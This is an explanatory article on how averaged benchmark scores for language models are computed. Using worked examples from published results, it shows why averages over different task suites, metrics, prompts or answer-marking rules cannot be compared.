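# Averaged benchmark scores for language models: how they are built and why averages over different task sets cannot be compared

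## From single questions to one number

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and the model can write an answer to a question by adding one token after another. Researchers measure the quality of these answers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for marking answers. Each benchmark covers a fairly narrow skill, so researchers often test a model on several and report a single figure, usually the mean of the scores. This figure is called a composite score, and the collection of benchmarks behind it is called a task suite.

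### Base models, instruction-tuned models and prompts

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or another question, because its training text contains both patterns. Developers then train the base model further on requests paired with good responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as a chat assistant.

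This second stage can change benchmark scores a lot without adding much knowledge. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on about 300,000 request-response pairs. Its score on a test of answering questions in many languages rose from 22 to about 61, while its score on a test of school and professional knowledge fell from 64 to about 62. The most likely explanation for the rise is that the tuned model had learned to give a short answer in the expected form.

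The prompt is the text a researcher gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains the question without solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples first, which gives a base model a pattern to continue. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. Under greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable next token, so each question gets one answer. Under sampling, it draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. These choices, along with the rules for extracting and marking the answer, make up a score's protocol. The harness is the software that prompts the model and marks its answers.

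### Why papers want one number

One common reason to average scores is to choose training data. Yang and colleagues compared 22 ways of putting together an instruction-tuning set for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. Including the untuned model, this gave 115 scores across five benchmarks, with a different model scoring highest on each benchmark. The untuned model did best on MMLU, a model tuned on a randomly chosen set did best on BIG-Bench Hard, and models tuned on three other sets led on the remaining benchmarks. Choosing one set therefore requires a rule for weighing gains on some benchmarks against losses on others. The mean of the five scores is such a rule, and it put the researchers' own method first, with 52.2.

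Comparisons of methods work the same way. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) has five benchmark columns, then one for the overall average and one for the change in that average. A reader in a hurry will look at the last two columns first.

Developers who announce a model want to show how it compares with its rivals. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) introduces an open base model and lists its scores beside those of other published models, but cautions that the models differ in data, architecture and training recipe all at once. Some organisations also rank models by a composite score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models commercially, describes its index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence", meant for comparing models.

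### Five common benchmarks

Yang and colleagues averaged scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, TyDiQA and TruthfulQA. Many papers on tuning small models use some of these five benchmarks, which differ in almost every way, including what a score of 50 means.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from freely available sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The test portion has 14,079 questions, at least 100 per subject. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 43.9% with few-shot prompts, and its subject scores were between 26% on college chemistry and 69% on US foreign policy. People without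 special training, recruited online, got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at roughly 90%, partly by educated guess.

GSM8K questions have no answer options, so guessing almost never works. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers produce about 8,500 school-level word problems, 1,319 of which form the test set. In one problem, six people at a party share three 12-packs of soda. Three people take three cans each, two take four each and one takes five, and the model has to work out how many cans remain (14). Problems take two to eight steps, but only the final number is marked, so a model that reasons badly and still reaches 14 gets full credit. The metric is again accuracy, often called exact match because the extracted answer has to equal the reference answer. Writing out the steps still matters a great deal.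 When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the number directly, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, is a selection from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its makers kept only tasks with a multiple-choice or exact-match metric, a human baseline and enough examples, then dropped every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, which left 23. These include working out dates, evaluating true-or-false expressions, closing sequences of brackets, detecting sarcasm and judging whether one event caused another. Some tasks have sub-tasks, such as logical deduction with three, five or seven objects, and *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) counts 27 tasks by treating these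 as separate. The usual metric is exact match. Guessing scores fairly well because eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025).

*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) tests reading in 11 languages, including Arabic and Telugu. The team collected 204,000 question-answer pairs by asking people to write questions whose answers they did not know, then pairing each question with a Wikipedia article. In the full version, the model has to find the answer in the whole article or recognise that it is not there. A simpler version covers nine languages and supplies only the passage that contains the answer.

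The metric is F1, which allows partial credit. Take the question "What are the types of matter?", with the reference answer "solid, liquid, gas, and plasma", and suppose the model writes "solid, liquid and gas". In the simpler version the marking works on words. All four of the model's words occur in the reference, so precision is 4/4. Four of the reference's five words occur in the model's answer, so recall is 4/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

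$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot P \cdot R}{P + R} = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.8}{1.8} \approx 0.89$$

The same answer would score zero under exact match. Researchers average F1 within each language and then across languages. Clark and colleagues warn against comparing the scores of two languages even within this benchmark, because the questions and the quality of the Wikipedia articles differ between languages.

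Unlike the other benchmarks, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) consists of questions, 817 in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot, for example, GPT-3 suggested arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore be perfectly truthful, so the paper also reports the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions and both truthful and informative on 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

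Later work often computes something slightly different under a similar name. Yang and colleagues measure the truthful rate and the informative rate separately, with two judge models, and multiply them. The product equals the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the two properties are independent, and in weak models they are not. In Lin and colleagues' results for GPT-3, 21% of answers were both truthful and informative. The false answers, 42% of the total, were all informative, so the informative rate was 21 + 42 = 63%. Multiplying that by the truthful rate of 58% gives about 37%, well above the actual 21%. For the human participant, the two calculations agree at 87%. The product can therefore overstate the performance of the kind of model that these studies compare.

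### Where these tests stand in 2026

The strongest models now score near the maximum on most of these benchmarks. Once many models do, a benchmark is saturated, and the remaining gaps are little help in telling which model is better. Kazemi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that leading models exceeded 90% on BBH and that new model reports no longer included it. The Artificial Analysis index of November 2026 combines nine evaluations, none of them among the five benchmarks. The index dropped even MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, in January 2026. But Epoch AI, a research group, computes an index from 59 benchmarks going back to 2023 that still includes MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, using scores that developers reported themselves.

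Research on small models, training data and fine-tuning still uses the older benchmarks. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), from November, tests its method for choosing training examples on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, with base models of seven and eight billion parameters. *HARP* (2026), from June, uses MMLU and GSM8K along with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and a 500-problem sample of the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH. One reason is that the older tests still separate small models from one another. In Yang and colleagues' figures, three untuned base models of this size score from 59.7 to 71.8 on MMLU and from 38.0 to 83.5 on GSM8K. Another reason is that researchers need earlier results to compare a new method with.

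The suites still vary from paper to paper. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection* uses HumanEval, a programming test, where Yang and colleagues use TruthfulQA, and both papers report an average over five benchmarks.

### Select, score, aggregate

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, describe the evaluation of a model $m$ on a benchmark $Q$ as three operations:

$$\text{EVALUATE}(m, Q) = \underset{q \,\in\, \text{SELECT}(Q)}{\text{AGGREGATE}} \big(\text{SCORE}(m, q)\big)$$

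SELECT picks the questions, SCORE turns the model's performance on each question $q$ into a number, and AGGREGATE combines those numbers. In the simplest case, plain accuracy, SELECT keeps every question, SCORE is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and AGGREGATE is the mean.

Selection, scoring and aggregation can each be done in more than one way. For selection, Yang and colleagues used 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 40 questions from each BBH sub-task and 100 from each of nine TyDiQA languages, which reduces the compute needed but makes the results noisier. There are two broad approaches to scoring, and *HARP* uses both. On MMLU it uses log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the option letters and takes the most probable letter as the answer, without generating any text. On GSM8K it uses generative scoring, in which the model writes out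 a solution under greedy decoding and the harness checks the final answer. Aggregation can take the mean over all questions, called a micro average, or the mean of the task scores, called a macro average. The two are equal when every task has the same number of questions, and otherwise generally differ.

The formula covers one benchmark. A composite score adds a second round of aggregation on top, over benchmarks instead of questions. With $K$ benchmarks in the suite, the usual form is

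$$C(m) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{EVALUATE}(m, Q_k)$$

The scores that Yang and colleagues report for the untuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 show the whole path:

| Benchmark | Published size | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects | Exact match | 59.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions in 38 categories | Truthful rate × informative rate | 30.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 test problems | Exact match | 38.0 |
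| BBH | 23 tasks, or 27 with sub-tasks | Exact match | 47.6 |
| TyDiQA | 204,000 question-answer pairs in 11 languages | F1 | 54.8 |
| Composite | | Mean of the five | 46.1 |

The GSM8K entry means that the model solved 76 of the 200 problems selected. One more correct solution would have raised that entry by half a point and the composite by a tenth of a point. Three of the five entries are percentages of questions answered correctly, but TyDiQA's is an average of partial credits and TruthfulQA's is a product of two rates. The composite of 46.1 is therefore not the percentage of correct answers on any set of questions.

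## Why averages over different task sets cannot be compared

A composite score of 46.1 tells a reader little until another score stands beside it, and the comparison works only if both come from the same task suite. Write $C_S(m)$ for the composite score of model $m$ on suite $S$. Suppose one paper reports model A's score on suite $S$, and another reports model B's score on suite $T$. Adding and subtracting $C_S(B)$, the score that B would get on A's suite, splits the difference between the two published numbers into two parts:

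$$C_S(A) - C_T(B) = \underbrace{\big[C_S(A) - C_S(B)\big]}_{\text{A's lead over B on } S} + \underbrace{\big[C_S(B) - C_T(B)\big]}_{\text{B's change from } T \text{ to } S}$$

The reader wants A's lead over B on $S$. B's change from $T$ to $S$ has nothing to do with A: it depends only on how hard B finds one suite compared with the other. Nobody knows its size unless someone has run B on both suites, and in that case there is no need for the decomposition, because A and B can be compared on $S$ directly. (Splitting the difference through A's score on $T$ works just as well, and then someone has to have run A on both.)

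### The same models on five benchmarks and on four

Both parts can be calculated from Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The team used a language model to find the low-quality examples in a pool of about 300,000 and to merge and rewrite them into 54,888 new ones. They then tuned Llama on the rewritten set and, for comparison, on the full pool. Their main table covers five benchmarks, but another table, which tests how much rewritten data is needed, leaves out TruthfulQA.

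| Llama-3.1-8B tuned on | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | Mean of five | Mean without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten set | 59.6 | 47.2 | 56.5 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Full set | 62.1 | 40.7 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Gap | −2.5 | +6.5 | −4.3 | +1.7 | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |

The five scores for the rewritten set sum to 287.0, for a mean of 57.4, and those for the full set sum to 284.2, for a mean of 56.84. Without TruthfulQA, the sums are 239.8 and 243.5, and the means are 59.95 and 60.875. (The paper prints 59.9 and 60.8, presumably because Yang and colleagues averaged the scores before rounding them.) The rewritten set has the higher average over all five benchmarks and the lower average over the four without TruthfulQA, although the models and their answers are the same in both comparisons.

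Now suppose a reader takes the rewritten-set score from the five-benchmark table and the full-set score from the four-benchmark table. The rewritten set seems to lose by 3.4 points:

$$57.4 - 60.8 = \underbrace{(57.4 - 56.8)}_{+0.6} + \underbrace{(56.8 - 60.8)}_{-4.0}$$

With the tables swapped, it seems to win by 3.1 points, because the same 4.0 points now count in its favor and outweigh its true deficit of 0.9. In both mixed comparisons, changing the suite shifts the result by more than four times the gap between the models, and in the opposite direction from that gap.

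The 4.0 points come from a simple property of means. If a model averages $m$ over $n$ benchmarks and scores $x$ on one more, its new average is

$$m + \frac{x - m}{n + 1}$$

The full-set model averages 60.9 on the four benchmarks and scores 40.7 on TruthfulQA, so adding TruthfulQA lowers its average by about 4 points, a fifth of the difference between the two scores.

Applying the same correction to every model would not make the averages comparable, because removing TruthfulQA changes each model's average by a different amount. In the same table, models trained on three other sets average 56.8 on five benchmarks, the same as the model trained on the full set. LESS and DEITA each selected the examples for one of these sets, and MathFusion generated the third by merging pairs of examples. Recomputed without TruthfulQA, the averages are 60.9 for LESS, 59.4 for DEITA and 56.5 for MathFusion.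 LESS gains 4.1 points, while MathFusion loses 0.3 because TruthfulQA is one of its better benchmarks.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) relates a system's score on a subset of tasks to its score on the full benchmark through a scale factor, a level shift and a residual. The scale factor and level shift are the same for every system, so on their own they would change the scores but not their order. The residual differs from system to system and can change the order. It is substantial for these four training sets, which tie on one suite but span more than four points on the other.

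A reader can make this mistake within a single paper. Yang and colleagues average Mistral and Llama over five benchmarks, but their main comparison for Qwen2.5-7B leaves out TruthfulQA and averages only four. With the rewritten set, Qwen scores 69.3 and Llama 57.4, a difference of 11.9 points. On the four benchmarks that both averages include, the difference is 9.4 points. The other 2.5 points arise because including TruthfulQA lowers Llama's average.

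Supplementary tables give Qwen averages over all five benchmarks, so the Qwen model tuned on the full set appears at 68.8 in one place and 63.3 in another. Adding the original high-scoring examples to the rewritten set lowers the average by 1.8 points on the same four benchmarks. But the supplementary table reports the five-benchmark average, 63.1, which is 6.2 points below the four-benchmark average of 69.3 for the rewritten set alone. The paper warns that the two groups of Qwen averages should be read separately.

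### When one more benchmark reverses the order

How easily can a change of suite reverse an order? Suppose A leads B by $d$ points on average over $n$ equally weighted benchmarks. The individual gaps then add up to $nd$. If someone adds one more benchmark, on which the gap is $g$, the new average gap is

$$d' = \frac{nd + g}{n + 1}$$

The denominator is positive, so $d'$ has the same sign as $nd + g$. The order therefore reverses exactly when $g$ and $d$ have opposite signs and $|g| > n|d|$.

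On the four benchmarks without TruthfulQA, the rewritten set trails by 0.925 points on average, so it needs a lead of more than $4 \times 0.925 = 3.7$ points on a fifth benchmark to come out ahead overall. It leads by 6.5 points on TruthfulQA, which puts its five-benchmark average ahead by $(-3.7 + 6.5)/5 = 0.56$ points.

The rule also applies to removing a benchmark. The five gaps add up to 2.8 points in favour of the rewritten set, so removing one benchmark reverses the order only if the rewritten set leads on it by more than 2.8 points. Only TruthfulQA meets this condition. The leads on BBH and TyDiQA are 1.7 and 1.4 points, so removing either one alone would not change the winner.

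Adding one benchmark can reverse a small lead. In the Llama table, the strongest simple baseline, which keeps the longest examples from the low-quality pool, averages 57.0, about 0.4 below the rewritten set. It would move ahead if it led by just over two points on a sixth benchmark. The lead is much safer with Mistral. There, the rewritten set beats the full set on all five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 6.3 points, so no subset or reweighting of them can reverse the order. The full set would need to lead by more than 17 points on a sixth benchmark to move ahead.

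For Llama, neither ranking is reliable, because both gaps are within the variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained each of the two models twice, and the standard deviation between the two full-set runs is 1.3 points on five benchmarks and 1.1 on four. One full-set run reached 57.7 on five benchmarks, above the rewritten set's mean of 57.4. The order of the printed means does reverse, but the tables are not enough to show which training set is better.

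### What two averages must share

Two composite scores are comparable if they rest on the same questions, weights, metrics and protocol.

Two papers can use the same benchmarks but different questions. Yang and colleagues drew their 200 GSM8K problems at random, and a paper that drew a different 200 would have run a slightly different test. Larger differences come from the mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pools 54 benchmarks and labels each question by subject, which let the researchers vary the mix while keeping everything else the same. They ran 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions, then simulated 1,000-question test sets in four ways: at random, balanced across subjects, and with the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena, two widely used general evaluations. They repeated this 100 times.

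A model's accuracy differed by 3.4 points on average between its best and worst mix, and by almost 5 points for the most sensitive model. In Korean the figures were 5.0 and 7.3. Some of these shifts are several times larger than the gaps in the Llama table, and they come from the choice of questions alone. The broad ranking mostly held, but particular pairs of models often changed order. Between science questions and questions on art and sports, 31 of the 105 possible pairs (29.5%) swapped places.

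Averages over benchmarks in different languages are especially tempting to compare, because the benchmarks often have matching names. More than half of English MMLU consists of humanities and social science questions, while 76% of its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, is science and technology. A model that scores lower on KMMLU may be weaker in Korean or weaker in science, and it is impossible to tell which from the two averages. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a grammar and translation benchmark in many languages, advises users not to compare its grammar scores across languages for this reason. No common scale of grammatical difficulty exists, so a lower score in one language may mean only that its questions are different. The translation scores can be compared, because the translations into every language start from the same source sentences.

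Filtering a benchmark can also turn it into a different test. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. They grouped questions that a model responded to in similar ways, then removed questions from over-represented groups. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often by a statistically significant amount. Scores on a cleaned or shortened benchmark may therefore not be interchangeable with scores on the original, and the size of the difference depends on the benchmark.

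Weights matter because leaving a benchmark out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Let TruthfulQA have weight $w$ in the Llama comparison and let the other four benchmarks share the rest equally. The rewritten set's lead is then

$$6.5w - 0.925(1 - w)$$

which is positive only when $w$ is above about 0.125. The rewritten set wins if truthfulness counts for more than an eighth of the total. The plain average of five gives it a fifth, the average of four gives it nothing, and the paper offers no argument for either figure. Other weighting schemes, such as counting every question equally, give still other values.

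Two averages can include the same benchmark but score it with different metrics. For GPT-3, the two ways of computing the TruthfulQA score give results about 16 points apart, which changes an average over five benchmarks by about three points.

Protocol covers everything else about how the score was obtained. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a different harness can move a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points. The decomposition at the start of this section also applies to protocols. The published difference is A's lead over B under one protocol plus the change in B's score between the two protocols.

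Model rankings can change dramatically. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six small Norwegian base models on the same classification tasks under two setups. Each model had been pretrained on a different collection of text. Both setups put five solved examples in the prompt and took the best score over several prompts. One setup hid the answer options and measured accuracy, while the other listed the options with letters and measured the probability of the right answer. The setups also differed in how they adjusted for answer length, rescaled each task's score and averaged over tasks.

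The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under one setup and last under the other, while two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite orders. A developer choosing a pretraining collection would have reached nearly opposite conclusions under the two setups. This is a single example, and because the setups differ in five choices, it does not show which choice contributed most to the reversal.

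### The case for a plain average on a fixed suite

When two models are evaluated on the same tests under the same protocol, a plain average is still useful. Its main advantage over more elaborate summaries is that anyone can check it. Finding the reversal in the Llama table took only addition and division, because Yang and colleagues printed the score on each benchmark. To check a more complicated statistic, a reader would need the raw data and the code.

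A plain average can also be split by benchmark, because the gap between two averages is the average of the gaps. The rewritten set's lead of 0.56 consists of +1.30 from TruthfulQA, +0.34 from BBH and +0.28 from TyDiQA, less 0.50 from MMLU and 0.86 from GSM8K. Readers who care about mathematics and not about truthfulness can therefore see that the overall lead does not apply to them.

A model's plain average does not change when other models join the comparison, but its score under some other methods can. One rescaling method that Qian and colleagues examine subtracts the mean score of all the models in the comparison from each task score and divides by their standard deviation. Adding a model changes the mean and standard deviation, so the other models' rescaled scores can change even though their answers have not.

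Averages are comparable only if the suite stays fixed, but benchmarks become saturated, and replacing one breaks the comparison with older results. For example, Artificial Analysis index scores from before and after the firm dropped MMLU-Pro have the same name but cover different suites, so they cannot be compared unless someone recomputes the older models' scores on the new suite.

### What a reader can do when the suites differ

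The simplest remedy is to recompute both averages using only the benchmarks that both papers report. This requires the score on each benchmark, which readers cannot recover from the average alone. The protocols must also match, because two papers can run the same benchmark differently. The two data-selection papers in the previous section that each average five benchmarks have four in common. If their protocols match, their averages become comparable once TruthfulQA is removed from one and HumanEval from the other.

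Comparing models only on the benchmarks they share can leave out the results on which they differ most. On the four benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, the untuned Qwen model averages 59.7 and the untuned Llama 49.9, so Qwen leads by almost ten points. But Qwen scores only 11.1 on TruthfulQA, where Llama scores 32.9, and with all five benchmarks the lead shrinks to 3.5. A comparison that left out TruthfulQA would miss Qwen's most serious weakness.

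Often little is left to compare. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found that only 7.6% of the possible combinations had a score. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped the sparsest models and benchmarks, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They looked for groups of models with complete scores on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmarks with a score for every model | Models in the largest group found |
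|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

Comparing half of these models on the same benchmarks limits the reader to four benchmarks, and using ten benchmarks leaves only seven models. Comparing each pair of models on the benchmarks they share keeps more of the data but may not give a consistent ranking. Suppose model A has scores on MMLU and GSM8K, B on GSM8K and BBH, and C on BBH and MMLU. If A beats B on GSM8K, B beats C on BBH, and C beats A on MMLU, none of the three is best.

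When the gap between two averages is large, a reader can sometimes tell which model leads by calculating what the missing score would have to be to close the gap. With the rewritten training set, Qwen has no TruthfulQA score in the main comparison, so its four-benchmark average of 69.3 is not comparable with Llama's five-benchmark average of 57.4. For Qwen's five-benchmark average to fall to Llama's level, its TruthfulQA score would have to be 9.9. The other tuned Qwen models in the paper score between 36 and 46 on that benchmark, so Qwen still leads, though by an unknown amount. The same calculation does not help with gaps of half a point, because almost any plausible score could decide which model leads.

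Missing scores can also be estimated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model account for more than 90% of the variation in each of the four complete groups above, because models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the others. This is the best argument that comparing on shared benchmarks loses little. Their method uses this pattern to predict unseen scores with a median error of 4.6 points, which is good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. But an error of 4.6 points on one benchmark moves a five-benchmark average by 0.9 points, as much as the larger of the two gaps between the Llama models. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) ranks the systems that were tested on each task and considers every complete ranking that keeps their order, so it does not need to fill in missing scores.

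## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and how answers are marked

A single multiple-choice question is enough to show how many choices a protocol involves.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, use an item from ARC-Easy, a set of real school science questions. It asks what Earth's core mostly consists of. With the wording slightly shortened, a zero-shot prompt looks like this:

```
Question: What is Earth's core mainly made of?
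 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The correct continuation is "B". A five-shot prompt has five other questions above this one in the same layout, each with the right letter after "Answer:". A chain-of-thought prompt also asks for reasoning, either by telling the model to think step by step or by including examples with written-out reasoning. The model might then write that basalt and quartz are typical of the crust, that the core is mostly metal and that the answer is therefore B. The harness has to find that B in a paragraph of text, whereas without chain of thought it can look at the next token.

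### Cloze, lettered and hybrid formulations

The same question can also reach the model with its options presented differently:

| Formulation | Options in the prompt | What the model has to find probable |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | None | The text "basalt", "iron", "magma" or "quartz" |
| Lettered | Listed with the letters A to D | The letter A, B, C or D |
| Hybrid | Listed without letters | The text "basalt", "iron", "magma" or "quartz" |

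In the cloze formulation, the prompt doesn't list the answer options. The harness puts each answer text after "Answer:" in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to it. This suits a base model, which has only learned to continue text, but it doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above". The lettered formulation is the ordinary exam format and requires the model to connect its answer with a label. The hybrid, which Qian and colleagues included in their comparison of setups for base models, lists the options but doesn't require a label.

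Small base models often cannot answer by letter. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, in both cloze and lettered form. The eight weakest scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze. For strong models, the cloze score far understates their ability: Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% without. The format that gives the higher score can also change during a single training run. When the team tested successive versions of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, the lettered scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, then rose past the cloze scores. A developer who looked only at lettered scores would have seen no progress up to that point.

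### From probabilities to a chosen answer

Log-likelihood scoring needs one number per option. Let $x$ be the prompt and let answer $a_i$ consist of the tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \dots$ The model gives each token a probability based on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, written $a_i^{<j}$, and the harness adds up the logarithms:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P\big(a_i^j \mid x,\, a_i^{<j}\big)$$

The option with the highest $\ell_i$ is the model's answer. With letters, each option is normally a single token, so the sum has one term. With full answer texts there are two problems. Every extra token lowers the sum, so short answers have an advantage. Some phrases are also more common than others whatever the question, so an unusual phrase has a disadvantage even when it is right. The usual corrections divide by the length of the answer in characters (or tokens), or subtract the answer's log-probability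 after a neutral prompt $u$ that contains only the word "Answer:":

$$s_i^{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_i}{|a_i|} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{prior}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i \mid u)$$

The prior correction also goes by the name PMI, for pointwise mutual information. With some invented probabilities for the question about Earth's core, the three scores pick three different answers:

| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after "Answer:" alone | $\ell_i$ | Length-corrected | Prior-corrected |
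|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 0.04 | 0.0002 | −3.22 | **−0.54** | 5.30 |
| iron | 0.05 | 0.0001 | −3.00 | −0.75 | **6.21** |
| magma | 0.06 | 0.0004 | **−2.81** | −0.56 | 5.01 |
| quartz | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.77 | 4.61 |

Only the prior correction gives the right answer here, but it isn't always the best choice. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, it gave all 15 models their highest score on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a passage, the length correction was best for all 15. On MMLU, the prior correction was best for eight models and the length correction for seven. A correction can also help by accident. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, dividing by characters slightly raises some models' scores because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

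### Reading an answer out of generated text

Generative scoring, as in Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), does not need these corrections, but the harness needs a rule for extracting the answer. This rule is often a regular expression, which is a pattern that a program searches for in text. Extraction rules fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge.

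Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found 15 recurring kinds of fault. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, has three ways of marking the same responses, and none is designated as the main one. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the response had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning of the response had to match.

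Some faults occur before the model has answered. RedSage-Bench stops generation at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 writes while it is still reasoning. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. On SecEval, the harness allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the harness marked the error messages as answers. The model scored 0.3% because letters in some error messages happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

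A score can also depend on how the harness treats responses it cannot parse. On one task, Gemma-4 gave parseable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's script left the other 998 out of the denominator and reported 100%. The score over all 1,000 questions is 0.2%.

Errors in marking mathematics answers often come from notation. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, marked answers to 500 competition problems with two widely used kinds of checking program. One rejected a correct fraction because the model had written it with the command for a larger typeface. Both rejected a bare "C" where the reference had "(C)". The base version of Qwen3-14B led the instruction-tuned version by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 with the other.

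### What solved examples do

For a base model, examples serve as the task description. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tests base models only with few-shot prompts, on the grounds that they cannot solve some complex tasks without examples. *FewMMBench* (2026), a set of tests that combine images and text, found that examples produced large gains in base models, in some cases more than ten points. Instruction-tuned models already did well zero-shot and gained little. Eight examples were no better than four.

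In instruction-tuned models, part of the apparent gain from few-shot examples comes from how answers are marked. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested a range of tuned models on GSM8K, telling them to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Common evaluation frameworks marked some correct solutions wrong because they took the last number in the response instead of the number in the box. Under that rule, few-shot prompts beat zero-shot prompts, because the examples led the models to finish in a form the script could read correctly. When the team changed the script to read the box, zero-shot prompts did best.

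They checked this by replacing parts of the examples with "xxx" under the original script. When they replaced the questions and reasoning but kept the closing phrase that introduces the answer, some of the benefit remained. When they replaced that phrase too, the score fell back to the zero-shot level. So the examples mostly taught the models where to put the answer.

This holds only for strong models. With the corrected script, examples still helped the small LLaMA3.2-1B and older models such as LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, presumably because these models could not produce the intermediate steps without them. Even when examples barely change the score, they change the answers. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times.

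With a chat model, there is also a choice between putting the five solved questions in a single user message and presenting them as earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered correctly. Neither format resembles the way people normally use such a model. Gu and colleagues leave the question of how to divide the prompt into messages to later work.

Scores reported under the heading "BBH" can come from different prompts. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* scores BBH with three worked chain-of-thought examples. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) scores it with no examples and no chain of thought, and also runs MMLU zero-shot.

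### Measuring the effect of tuning

It seems natural to test each kind of model in the way that suits it, so a paper may print a few-shot score for the base model beside a zero-shot score for the tuned one. The difference between them is not the effect of tuning. Let $B_0$ and $B_8$ be a base model's scores with no examples and with eight, and $T_0$ and $T_8$ the scores of its tuned version. Then

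$$T_0 - B_8 = \underbrace{(T_0 - B_0)}_{\text{effect of tuning, zero-shot}} - \underbrace{(B_8 - B_0)}_{\text{base model's gain from examples}}$$

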